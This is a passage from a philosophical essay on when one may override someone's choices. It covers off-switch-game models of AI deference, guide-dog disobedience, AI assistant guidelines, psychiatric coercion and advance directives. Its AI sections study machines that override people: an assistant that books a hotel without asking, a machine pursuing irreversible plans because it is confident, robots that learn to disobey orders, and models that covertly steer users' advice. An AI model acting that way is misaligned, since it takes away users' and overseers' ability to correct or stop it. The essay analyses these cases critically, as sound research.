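Asking yields 0.8 × 10 = 8, because Leo vetoes the bad moves. If the move had a 0.95 chance of being good, acting would yield 8.5 and asking 9.5, so the advantage of asking would shrink from 4 to 1. If Nora were certain the move was good, she would gain nothing by asking.

### When the subject makes mistakes

Leo may also judge wrongly. Suppose he gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the move is good or bad. Asking then yields

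0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.2 × e × 20 = 8 − 12e.

This is more than 4 as long as e is below 1/3. So Nora should ask Leo and obey him even if he gets a quarter of such decisions wrong, although she would be wrong only a fifth of the time if she always went ahead. She judges more reliably than he does, so premise 2 is true. But acting yields 4 and asking yields 5, so premise 3 is false if we compare acting with asking. Asking yields more because all her mistakes are bad moves, which lose 20 each, while most of his are refusals of good moves, which forgo only 10 each.

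Now suppose that Leo is wrong a fifth of the time. In 100 cases like this, he would answer as follows.

| | Leo accepts | Leo refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Move would be good** | 64 | 16 |
| **Move would be bad** | 4 | 16 |

Although half of his 32 refusals are mistakes, overriding them all would lose more than it gained (16 × 20 = 320 against 16 × 10 = 160). Overriding him would produce a net gain only if she were right in more than two-thirds of their disagreements.

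It also matters which way the subject errs. Wängberg and colleagues allow the subject to make one kind of mistake more often than the other. If Leo agreed to everything, asking him would yield 4, the same as not asking. If he never accepted a bad move but refused half of the good ones, asking would also yield 4. So Leo being too cautious is a greater risk for Nora than Leo being too agreeable, at least compared with moving him regardless.

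Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In their model, the chance that Leo accepts is

1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)),

where a higher β means that he chooses more erratically. With β at 10, he accepts 73% of the good moves and 12% of the bad ones, and asking yields about 5.4. This seems a reasonable description of someone choosing lunch. It fits Harsanyi's Ron badly, since having his life at stake didn't teach him which drug was better.

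Sometimes the subject's answer is hardly worth having. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, and say that it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. Their general formula makes clear why. If Nora's uncertainty about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of asking over her next-best option is

σ²s − |μ|c.

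Here, s measures how strongly the subject's chance of accepting rises with U, and c is the chance that the subject reverses the knower's best guess. With the toddler, σ² is small because there is little doubt about what to do, and s is close to zero because the child's choice has almost nothing to do with whether the car is driving well. That leaves only the harm of stopping the car for no reason.

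The model also assumes that asking has no downside and that bypassing someone does no harm in itself, but either assumption can be false. If finding his house emptied would upset Leo by 2 units, however much he liked the flat, acting would yield only 2, and Nora should ask him unless he is wrong at least half the time. Mill's officer at the unsafe bridge, on the other hand, has no time to ask.

### What overconfidence does

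Nora may be wrong about how likely the move is to suit Leo. Suppose she puts the chance at 0.95 when it is really 0.8. She believes that acting would yield 8.5 and that asking would yield 9.5 − 10.5e, so she asks only if e is below about 0.095. If Leo is wrong a fifth of the time (e = 0.2), she moves him without asking, because she expects 8.5 from acting and only 7.4 from asking. At the true probability, acting yields 4 on average and asking would yield 5.6.

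Even if she is right about how often Leo makes mistakes, her overconfidence about the flat will mislead her about his refusals. She would expect 19 out of every 23 refusals to be mistakes, when only half are. So the more she overrates her plan, the less she learns when Leo tells her it is a bad one.

Too little confidence can also do harm. If Nora put the chance at 0.5 and Leo was wrong 40% of the time, she would expect to lose whether she acted or asked, so she would give up on the flat, even though moving him would in fact have yielded 4. Although an overconfident machine is hard to correct, an underconfident one is not much use, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn designers against simply making a machine as unsure as possible.

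How confident the knower must be before acting alone depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If moving meant selling Leo's house, and a bad move left him worse off by 50 instead of 20, acting would be worse than doing nothing even with an 80% chance of success. Asking would still be the best option as long as Leo was wrong less than 44% of the time.

### Asking without obeying

Nora could ask Leo what he thinks and then decide for herself. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that this is very different from leaving the decision to him. She can ignore his advice, so by her own estimate hearing it can't make things worse, but obeying him can, because she gives up the freedom to ignore him.

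Neth's example is Rob, an AI assistant that is thinking of booking a hotel for Alice. Rob considers every value between −10 and 90 equally likely, so there is a 90% chance that she would be glad of the booking. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. If Alice never gives a misleading answer, proposing the hotel and doing as she decides is worth 40.5. If she gives one with probability ε, it is worth

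40.5 − 41ε,

which is less than 40 once ε is above about 1.2%. At 2%, Rob does better by its own estimate to book without asking. It could also ask her, but there would be no point, because it would book the hotel whatever she answered.

The threshold is so low partly because a bad hotel would do Alice very little harm. Neth worries more about large and permanent changes, such as turning the sky orange forever to stop climate change. A machine that was confident enough in such a plan and slightly doubtful about people's answers would also calculate that it should go ahead.

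Neth accepts that if Rob's initial beliefs are reasonable, he is behaving sensibly, since answers are sometimes misleading. But nobody can guarantee that his beliefs are reasonable, and the model was supposed to show that a machine would defer to people even if those beliefs weren't exactly right. The same problem arises with Nora. If she is right that Leo is wrong a fifth of the time, she will follow his refusal even if she only promised to listen. If she is overconfident, she will listen and then move him anyway, unless she promised to obey.

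So far, Leo's advantage has been that he knows himself. But Nora may know things he doesn't, such as that the flat is damp. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) study cases in which each party may know something the other doesn't. If the subject knows everything relevant that the knower knows, the knower loses nothing by always asking. If the knower knows everything relevant that the subject knows, it loses nothing by deciding alone. When both have private information, sometimes asking and sometimes deciding alone can be better than following either rule. But if the knower can tell the subject everything it knows, always asking is again as good as any other policy.

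This result supports letting the singer decide once his surgeon has told him his chances, but only if he can use that information, because Garber and colleagues assume a perfectly rational subject. It does not cover a man who hears the figures but is too frightened to take them in.

### Learning when an order is a mistake

People who look after someone usually face many decisions and can learn from the earlier ones. Suppose Nora does Leo's weekly shopping from a list, and he sometimes writes down the wrong thing. She could buy what is on the list, or work out his tastes from all his lists so far and buy whatever she thinks he would like best.

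Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) compared these two policies in simulations in *Should Robots be Obedient?*. Each round offers ten actions, each with ten features, which for groceries might include price and sweetness. The subject gives every feature a fixed weight, and an action's value to the subject is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight. The subject orders the knower to take one of the actions, usually a good one, and makes small mistakes more often than large ones. The knower sees the features and the orders but not the weights. It estimates the weights from the orders and takes the action with the highest estimated value, whether or not the subject ordered it.

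Milli and colleagues prove that a knower that has a correct model and makes the best possible use of the evidence never does worse on average than one that always obeys. If the subject sometimes errs, the knower does better, but only by sometimes disobeying. In the long run, it follows an order only when the order is the best one. The knower can improve more on an erratic subject's orders, but it takes longer to learn what such a subject wants.

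All this depends on the agent's model of the person being correct. Suppose Nora has learned that Leo prefers shortbread to ginger biscuits, and she considers only taste and price when judging what he wants. This week he orders ginger biscuits because the boy next door, who likes them, is coming to visit. Shortbread would be worth 6 to Leo. Ginger biscuits would be worth 8, with 3 for the taste and 5 for the boy's pleasure. Nora compares only 6 with 3, concludes that Leo ordered the wrong biscuits by mistake, and brings shortbread. The better she knows his taste in biscuits, the more confident she is in this wrong conclusion.

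She would do much less harm by considering something that doesn't matter to him, such as the colour of the packet. She might obey a few mistaken orders because she thought he had chosen by colour, but over time she would learn from his lists that colour makes no difference to him.

The simulations followed the same pattern. Knowers whose models included superfluous features obeyed more often than they would have with the correct model, but they still did better than if they had always obeyed, and eventually gained as much as anyone could. Knowers whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed too often, and some did worse than if they had always obeyed. It is therefore safer to credit someone with too many concerns than with too few. A surgeon who thinks only about survival and pain will mistake a singer's refusal for confusion, because she hasn't considered how much the singer's voice matters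 to him.

Milli and colleagues also suggest how a knower might notice that its list of features is missing something. It obeys the first ten orders. Then, for each order separately, it finds the feature weights that best explain the order and checks whether it would have chosen the same action with those weights. If its list is right, it nearly always would, because some set of weights can usually explain a single order. If it often would have chosen differently, its list is probably missing a feature, and it should keep obeying. In the simulations, knowers that used this check did better than those that didn't when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

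The check works with a fairly crude method that estimates the weights by finding those that best fit the orders. If the knower misjudges how error-prone the subject is, this method gets all the weights wrong by the same factor, so the same action still looks best. The method that would be ideal with a correct model lacks this protection.

Nora can spend ten weeks buying whatever Leo writes down, but the singer's surgeon can't run ten trials, because the singer has only one larynx. The check also detects only omissions that make individual orders hard to explain, and it assumes that the subject's mistakes follow a known pattern, which nobody can learn from behaviour alone. Milli and colleagues conclude that machines should eventually decide for themselves when to follow an order, but that for now they should err on the side of obedience.

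### Guide dogs

Guide dogs obey nearly all the time and disobey only to protect their handler. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, explains that trainers teach them to refuse a command that would lead the handler into danger. If the handler tells the dog to go forward when a car is coming, the dog stays where it is.

The dog is well placed to override this particular command because it can see the car, the handler can't, and it can only warn him by refusing. It doesn't need to know where he is going or whether the trip is worthwhile. Refusing may save his life, and if there was no danger, he has only had a short wait. If being hit is a thousand times as bad as waiting, the dog should refuse whenever the chance of a collision is above roughly one in a thousand, even if most of its refusals turn out to be unnecessary.

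The handler also agrees to this in advance by choosing to work with a dog that he knows will sometimes refuse. The refusal serves his own aim of crossing the road alive. A dog that refused to take him to the pub because drinking was bad for him would need a different kind of authority, because it would be overriding his aim.

Mirsky wants designers to give machines a similar ability. A robot guide would have a standing goal, such as the handler's safety, work out what the handler was trying to do, and check whether the two were compatible. If they weren't, it could suggest another route, ask a question or, if necessary, refuse. Mirsky proposes starting research with machines that fully share their users' objectives and act within clearly defined limits, with human designers keeping ultimate control.

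Some of Mirsky's examples go well beyond the guide dog, such as a grammar checker that corrects a critical error in a legal document after the user has dismissed the suggestion. But that user has seen the warning and rejected it, nobody is about to come to harm, and lawyers sometimes have good reasons for odd wording. Mirsky does recognise that overriding people is riskier in fields such as surgery, education and mental health, where the rules are less clear and it can take a long time to find out whether a decision was right.

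### What developers tell AI assistants to do

People now ask AI assistants about their health, relationships and careers, so developers have to decide how far an assistant should go against a user's wishes for the user's own good. The developers' published guidance mostly favours giving advice and then accepting the user's decision.

In January 2026, Anthropic published a new "constitution" for its AI model Claude (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*). The company uses the document in training, though it acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to it. *Constitutional adapters*, a 2026 paper on correcting models' behaviour, reprints guidance in which Anthropic counts it as a fault to be condescending about users' ability to make informed decisions. Anthropic also objects there to giving users a watered-down version of what they asked for without telling them,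 which would override their wishes in a way they could not detect.

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how models should follow instructions, resolve conflicts and respect users' freedom, according to the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*. When OpenAI announced one version, it said the document balances users' autonomy with precautions against facilitating harm or abuse. A specification printed in *SIGMA* (2026) says more explicitly that the model should make clear any risks the user may not have considered and then respect the user's choice, because the user has to live with the consequences. An example in *SpecEval* (2025), which tests whether models follow such specifications, likewise recommends giving people helpful context rather than overriding their decisions.

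This is good advice for users like Leo, who make mistakes but usually know what suits them. It is harder to apply to someone in distress. *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026) points out that doing what such a person asks may enable harm, while overriding the request undermines autonomy and trust. It adds that current methods offer little guidance on responses between these two.

Assistants can also be too obliging. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, argue that training encourages this because developers reward the answers people prefer at the time. They cite research in which people readily followed an AI's personal advice but were no better off for it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, found that users gave higher ratings to exchanges with more potential to disempower them.

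Anderson and colleagues would like developers to offer a separate, opt-in mode that aims at users' long-term well-being. Users could choose an assistant that carries out requests, one that thinks problems through with them, or a coach that challenges them. When the assistant disagreed, it would briefly explain why, for instance by referring to the user's own goals, and the user could overrule it. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, similarly distinguishes "consented guidance" from "technocratic imposition".

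A user who chooses the coach is somewhat like the guide dog's handler, but has agreed to something much vaguer. The handler knows that the dog will refuse to walk in front of cars, but someone who asks for a coach in January may not foresee which of his plans it will object to in June. This is much less worrying because he can overrule the coach, although Anderson and colleagues admit that default settings and labels can still steer people.

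Advice can also steer users. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) put 220 contested questions to six language models, such as whether an employee should report a colleague's mistake. The models could argue for either side almost equally well when asked to, but when advising a user who faced the decision, they covertly steered the advice towards their own opinions. A user who follows such advice has made the choice himself, and an assistant that then respects his choice is following the guidelines, even though he can't overrule influence he hasn't noticed.

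## If the person is grateful afterwards, was the override right?

In the summer of 1973, a propane gas explosion killed Dax Cowart's father and burned more than two-thirds of Cowart's body. It left him blind and without the use of his hands. For more than a year, doctors gave him treatments so painful that he demanded they stop and let him die. They brought in a psychiatrist, hoping he would declare Cowart incompetent. He and a second psychiatrist both found Cowart competent, but the doctors continued the treatment.

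Cowart later took a law degree, wrote poetry and learned karate. In a public discussion with the law professor Robert Burt in 1996, transcribed in Cowart and Burt's *Confronting Death*, he said that he was happier than most people and had been wrong to think a life like his wouldn't be worth living. When someone in the audience asked if he was now glad that the doctors had fought his request to die, he said no. He was grateful that they had honestly tried to act in his best interest, but in the same circumstances he would still want the freedom to refuse treatment and die. According to CU Anschutz's *Dax Cowart died*, he held this view until he died.

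People often defend an override by predicting that the person will be grateful later. Parents do this when they insist on piano lessons, and psychiatrists have done it when admitting patients to hospital by force. The psychiatrist Alan Stone called this the "thank you" theory.

### Three things gratitude might mean

Someone who says thank you may mean that things turned out well, that he was wrong to refuse, or that the other person was entitled to overrule him. Suppose Tom's brother hides Tom's passport because he thinks Tom is too tired to travel, and the plane Tom misses then crashes. Tom may be very glad that his brother did it. But Tom wasn't wrong to want to board a plane that everybody had reason to think was safe, and his brother wasn't entitled to hide the passport.

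Cowart's case divides in a similar way. He valued the life he ended up with, though he said he wouldn't want to go through that kind of pain again. His main reason for refusing treatment had been the pain, which he knew would end eventually but wasn't willing to bear until then. A distant second was his expectation of what life would be like for him, which he admitted he had misjudged. So his later happiness shows that he was wrong about his future, but not that he was wrong about whether the pain was worth it.

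Gratitude is most useful as evidence for premise 3, that the override leaves the person better off. It has much less to do with premise 4. If Bob has the right to refuse a feeding tube, his doctor doesn't gain a right to insert one by correctly predicting that he will be pleased. Anger proves no more than gratitude does, since a man whom Mill's officer pulls back from the unsafe bridge may never forgive the officer for tearing his coat.

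A doctor also has to decide before her patient can be grateful, so she can rely only on a forecast of his gratitude. The best basis for that forecast is what earlier patients said.

### What patients say afterwards

Gardner, Lidz and colleagues (1999), in *Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization*, interviewed 433 people within two days of their admission to one of two American psychiatric hospitals. They interviewed 62% of them again a few weeks after discharge. Of the 64 who had said at admission that they didn't need to be in hospital, 33 (52%) thought at the second interview that they had needed it. Of the 198 who had said they needed it, only 9 had changed their minds.

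That gives the doctors some support, but many of these patients had entered hospital voluntarily. Of the committed patients who had thought they didn't need to be there, 61% still thought so afterwards. Patients who felt coerced at admission were also less likely to change their minds (44%) than those who didn't feel coerced (72%).

Many patients missed the second interview, mostly because the researchers couldn't find them. About 104 of the original 433 had denied needing hospital, and roughly 40 of these never gave a second answer. The true share who changed their minds is about 32% if none of the 40 did, and about 70% if they all did. Neither extreme is likely, because the missing patients' first answers were similar to those of the other patients, but the 52% is still uncertain.

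Gardner and colleagues found little sign that coerced patients were grateful, even if they now thought they had needed treatment. On average, patients felt just as coerced at the second interview as at the first. These findings make it unlikely that patients had simply become more cheerful about everything. Some may have suspected from the start that they needed treatment but been unwilling to admit it while others were pressuring them, in which case fewer really changed their minds.

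Gardner and colleagues cite the philosopher Alan Wertheimer, who argues that later approval doesn't cancel the earlier refusal, but that if a reasonable number of patients come to approve, we may have been right "not to place excessive value on the earlier refusal". This seems a sensible use of the evidence, but it depends on what number counts as reasonable. On these figures, a doctor about to commit a patient who says he doesn't need hospital should expect that the patient will probably still say so afterwards.

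Eating disorders are a harder test, because resisting treatment is part of the illness. Guarda, Pinto and colleagues (2007), in *Perceived Coercion and Change in Perceived Need for Admission*, questioned 139 patients when they arrived at a specialist unit and two weeks later. On arrival, 46 did not agree that they needed to be there, but after two weeks 20 of those 46 (43%) did. Again, the patients' sense of coercion stayed the same. The editorial *Eating Disorders and Coercion* discussed the study but nevertheless claimed that the feeling of coercion does not last long.

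All the adults in this study had formally agreed to admission, although Tan, Stewart and colleagues (2010) note that such patients often face compulsion without any legal order. The under-18s, whose parents had admitted them, felt more coerced than the adults, and only 3 of the 16 who had initially not accepted the need for admission later accepted it, compared with 17 of the 30 adults. The patients were still in treatment when they gave their second answers, so some may have answered to please the staff or to go home sooner. Only 139 of the 299 patients admitted during the study completed both questionnaires. The others had shorter stays on average, and Guarda and colleagues concede that these patients may have been less compliant or more coerced.

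A later and much larger study in 11 European countries included only patients admitted to hospital against their will. They rated their admission from 0 (entirely wrong) to 10 (entirely right). After one month, 55% gave a rating above 5, and after three months 63% did. The share at three months ranged from 46% at the Swedish site to 86% at the Italian one, and the differences between patients that the researchers measured did not explain the variation. Some hospitals may have admitted people more wisely or treated them better, or patients in some places may be readier to say that their doctors were right.

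The 63% is based on 1,497 of the 4,651 eligible patients. The rest had left hospital before researchers could approach them, were too ill, refused to take part, dropped out or didn't answer. So we know that about a fifth of all eligible patients approved of their admission after three months, but not what most of the others thought. In England, only 40% of the patients researchers re-interviewed after a year thought their admission had been justified.

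Approval is also different from benefit. Priebe, Katsakou and colleagues found in *Predictors of clinical and social outcomes following involuntary hospital admission* (2011) that patients on average made only limited gains in health and social circumstances in the year after a forced admission. They might have done much worse at home, but they don't know whether they would have, so we can't learn it from their approval.

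A survey that asks patients afterwards whether they are grateful leaves out those who died, the people for whom things went worst. The iaedp Foundation's *Involuntary Treatment of Patients with Eating Disorders* cites a study in which 12.7% of patients detained for anorexia had died by follow-up, compared with 2.6% of voluntary patients. The detained patients may well have been more ill to begin with, so this doesn't show that detention killed anyone. Cowart tried to kill himself twice in the seven years after he left hospital. If he had died, nobody would have heard that he came to love his life, or that he still blamed his doctors.

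### When the override produces the approval

In *Becoming a Vampire*, the philosopher L. A. Paul (2014) imagines that you can become an elegant, immortal vampire. All your friends have done it. They say that they love it and would never go back, and that a mere human can't understand what it is like. Paul thinks it would be suspect to rely on their word alone, because they now have the preferences of vampires.

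Suppose a vampire bites you while you are saying no, and the next day you are delighted, as anyone would have predicted. Your delight shows that the new life suits a vampire, but you were a human when you refused.

How much approval tells us depends on how often people would also approve of a bad override. Suppose that half of all overrides of a certain kind are good for the person, and that 90% of people approve of the good ones. If 20% approve of the bad ones too, the chance that an override was good, given that the person approves of it, is

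0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) ≈ 82%.

If 85% approve of the bad ones, it is

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.85) ≈ 51%,

which is hardly better than before we asked.

Treatment can change someone's mind by restoring her judgment rather than replacing her values. Guarda and colleagues suggest that some of their patients came to approve of their treatment because they were no longer starving, and starvation affects how people think. If so, their later judgment was better than their earlier one. One test is whether the person again cares about what she cared about before she fell ill. A woman who recovers from a psychosis and wants her job and her friends again is a good judge of whether she needed help. The test is less useful for someone who has had anorexia since she was 13, because she has no adult life before the illness to compare with.

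A person may also be glad of either outcome, as Mary would have been with either of her employer's health plans. Suppose Ruth's tutor holds back her form and she stays at university. At forty she is a mathematician, loves her work and thanks him. But if she had gone to the bakery, she might have come to love baking and been just as thankful to a friend who helped her leave. The tutor can learn only how she feels about the life she led. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, accept that people's own judgement may not settle life-changing decisions like this one. They think some other measure of welfare might, although it is doubtful whether such different lives can be compared at all.

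People also have good reason to make peace with what they can't undo. When doctors told Cowart he would live whether or not he had one last skin graft, he resolved to "make the best of a bad situation", though he says he didn't really do so at first. Wilson and Gilbert's work on forecasting suggests that people usually come to terms with such things sooner than they expect. Ruth would be foolish to spend forty years as a mathematician wishing she were baking, and learning to love her work improves her life. But if she would have made peace with either decision, making peace with this one is no evidence that her tutor chose well.

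He would learn more by asking while she could still change course. If he held back the form for one term, then gave it to her, and she tore it up, that would be much better evidence than her thanks twenty years later.

### Values that would have changed anyway

People sometimes come to see things differently whether or not anyone overrides them. Davies (2017), in *Paternalism and Evaluative Shift*, defends some paternalism on this basis, using the example of a woman who cares far more about her youth than about her old age. She saves nothing and ignores any health problem that won't trouble her while she is young. She isn't confused, and she may even foresee that she will regret her choices and think them worthwhile anyway. When she is old, poor and ill, she no longer shares the values that made them seem worthwhile. Her regret goes further than that of someone who loses a sensible bet, who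 can be sorry about the money and still think the bet was sensible.

Davies points out that people know their present values better than anyone else does, but have no inside knowledge of the values they will hold in forty years. Someone who has watched many people grow old may predict those later values better. Leaving a young person alone respects only her present idea of a good life, because the idea she will have in old age will come too late to make any difference. Davies would therefore let the state take some of the young person's earnings and keep them for her until she is old.

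This is a better argument than an appeal to gratitude, because the pension scheme doesn't create the wish for a pension. The argument also doesn't require anyone to say that the young woman is irrational. But the scheme will also apply to people whose values never change, who give up things they want in their youth for money they care little about. Davies accepts that a change of values is rarely certain, and he doesn't say exactly how likely it must be. He suggests that a considerable risk of ending up below some decent minimum would be enough. He wouldn't stop Jane from getting a tattoo, even if she will later find it crass, because the tattoo won't stop her from living as she likes.

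Other people could also wait and help the woman when she is old, without overriding anyone. Davies replies that helping her then may be much more expensive for them, and that they may choose the cheaper course. That may be a good reason for compulsory saving, but it is partly about other people's money, so a case that relies heavily on it is less about her good.

### A right to find out

Leaving university might change what Ruth cares about, and she can't know what the new life would be like until she has lived it. Paul calls such experiences transformative. Akhlaghi (2022), in *Transformative experience and the right to revelatory autonomy*, argues that people have a moral right to decide for themselves whether to have them, and so to discover who they will become. If the tutor could interfere only when it would leave Ruth better off, he could never tell whether he was allowed to, because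 neither of them can know beforehand whether it would. He also wouldn't know whether to count the interests she has now or those she would have afterwards. Akhlaghi avoids both problems by giving the right to the person facing the choice. If he is correct, Ruth's thanks at forty don't show that her tutor respected her right to decide at nineteen.

The right has limits. Akhlaghi thinks others may stop someone who wants to cut off the lower half of his body to find out what that is like. They also need a much weaker reason to interfere with someone's first cheeseburger than with her choice to go to university. Akhlaghi is writing only about experiences that people choose, so his argument doesn't directly cover Cowart, who didn't choose to be in an explosion. In *Don't Tell Me to Change*, Silver (2026) argues that we also have a right *not* to undergo such experiences, because by declining them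 we can affirm the choices we have already made. That right would explain why it is wrong to turn someone into a vampire after she has refused, however much she later enjoys being one.

Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald (2025), in *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?*, reject the special new right that Akhlaghi proposes. They argue that his account has as much trouble as its rivals with what nobody can know in advance, and that the right covers the wrong set of choices. But they agree with him that interfering with such choices is justified much less often than people tend to think.

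Akhlaghi counts even rational persuasion as interference that needs a justification. This seems too strict, and Cowart, who had more reason than most to resent interference, didn't object to persuasion. He told Burt that a doctor should ask why a patient is refusing, and that he himself would be comfortable confronting the patient and having a lively debate. He also described refusing an operation on his hands because earlier ones had hurt so much. A medical student visited him every day, learned why he was refusing, and eventually persuaded him to talk to the director of the burn ward. The director promised to control the pain, Cowart agreed to the operation, and the director kept his word.

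### Agreeing beforehand

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He orders his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore him when he begs them to let him go. A patient can give similar instructions in advance. Suppose Helen has bipolar disorder. During her manic episodes she hardly sleeps, feels magnificent and spends her savings. While she is well, she writes that if she goes three nights without sleep and starts spending heavily, her doctors should admit her for up to two weeks, even if she refuses.

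Her consent is better evidence than later gratitude. She gave it before she was admitted, so the admission can't have produced it. Her doctors have it when they need to decide, and doctors have such consent from everyone who signs an instruction like hers, including those who later die or disappear. Consenting is also a decision rather than a prediction, like choosing to walk with a guide dog that will sometimes refuse a command.

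But when the episode comes, Helen may say that she has never felt better, and that the timid woman who signed the paper has no right to lock her up. Villiger (2024) describes a similar problem. Anyone facing a transformative choice has to decide whether to go by their past preferences, their present ones or those the experience will produce. The paper Helen signed shows what she wanted when she was well, but it can't by itself show why that should count for more than what she wants now.

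Davies considers someone who wanted an intervention in advance but opposes it when it comes. He thinks the earlier wish has no authority unless there is a further reason to prefer it, for example that the present wish isn't autonomous. Helen's doctors may have such a reason, since mania can badly impair judgement. They can also use Davies's own argument about the pension. Leaving the manic Helen alone would also harm the Helen who recovers, because she will have to pay the debts.

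Her instruction is also based on experience, because she has been through these episodes before and recovered. Ben-Moshe's Mr. R., by contrast, had never been paralysed when he told his wife that he would never prefer death. If he still wants to die after a year on a ventilator, it is hard to see why his earlier guess should take priority. If Helen is well and has simply changed her mind about hospitals, her instruction shouldn't bind her either, just as a promise to herself to give up chocolate wouldn't.

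Someone still has to decide that the episode has begun. Three nights without sleep might mean mania or a new baby, and a doctor who treats Helen's refusal as proof of mania will never find out when he is wrong. She can reduce this risk by listing signs that others can check and naming a friend who must agree that they are present. The opposite risk is that nobody reads her instructions. Cowart said in 1996 that, according to studies, doctors ignored advance instructions in their patients' records more than half the time.

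The time limit matters too. Burt wanted patients like Cowart to give their doctors time to relieve the pain and talk things over before the doctors accepted a refusal as final. Cowart was willing to give up some freedom for the sake of better decisions. He would have allowed a day at most with pain like his, and weeks or perhaps months without it, but not years. He worried that doctors would always use the maximum, and he didn't know how to protect a patient who had listened, tried what they suggested and still wanted to stop. Helen's handwritten limit of two weeks gives her some of that protection.

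When she is well again, she can renew, change or withdraw the instruction. If she renews it, she approves of the last admission and consents to the next one, and gratitude alone would not give her doctors that consent. Cowart asked himself a similar question several times a year, whether he would want the right to refuse if it all happened again, and he always answered yes.
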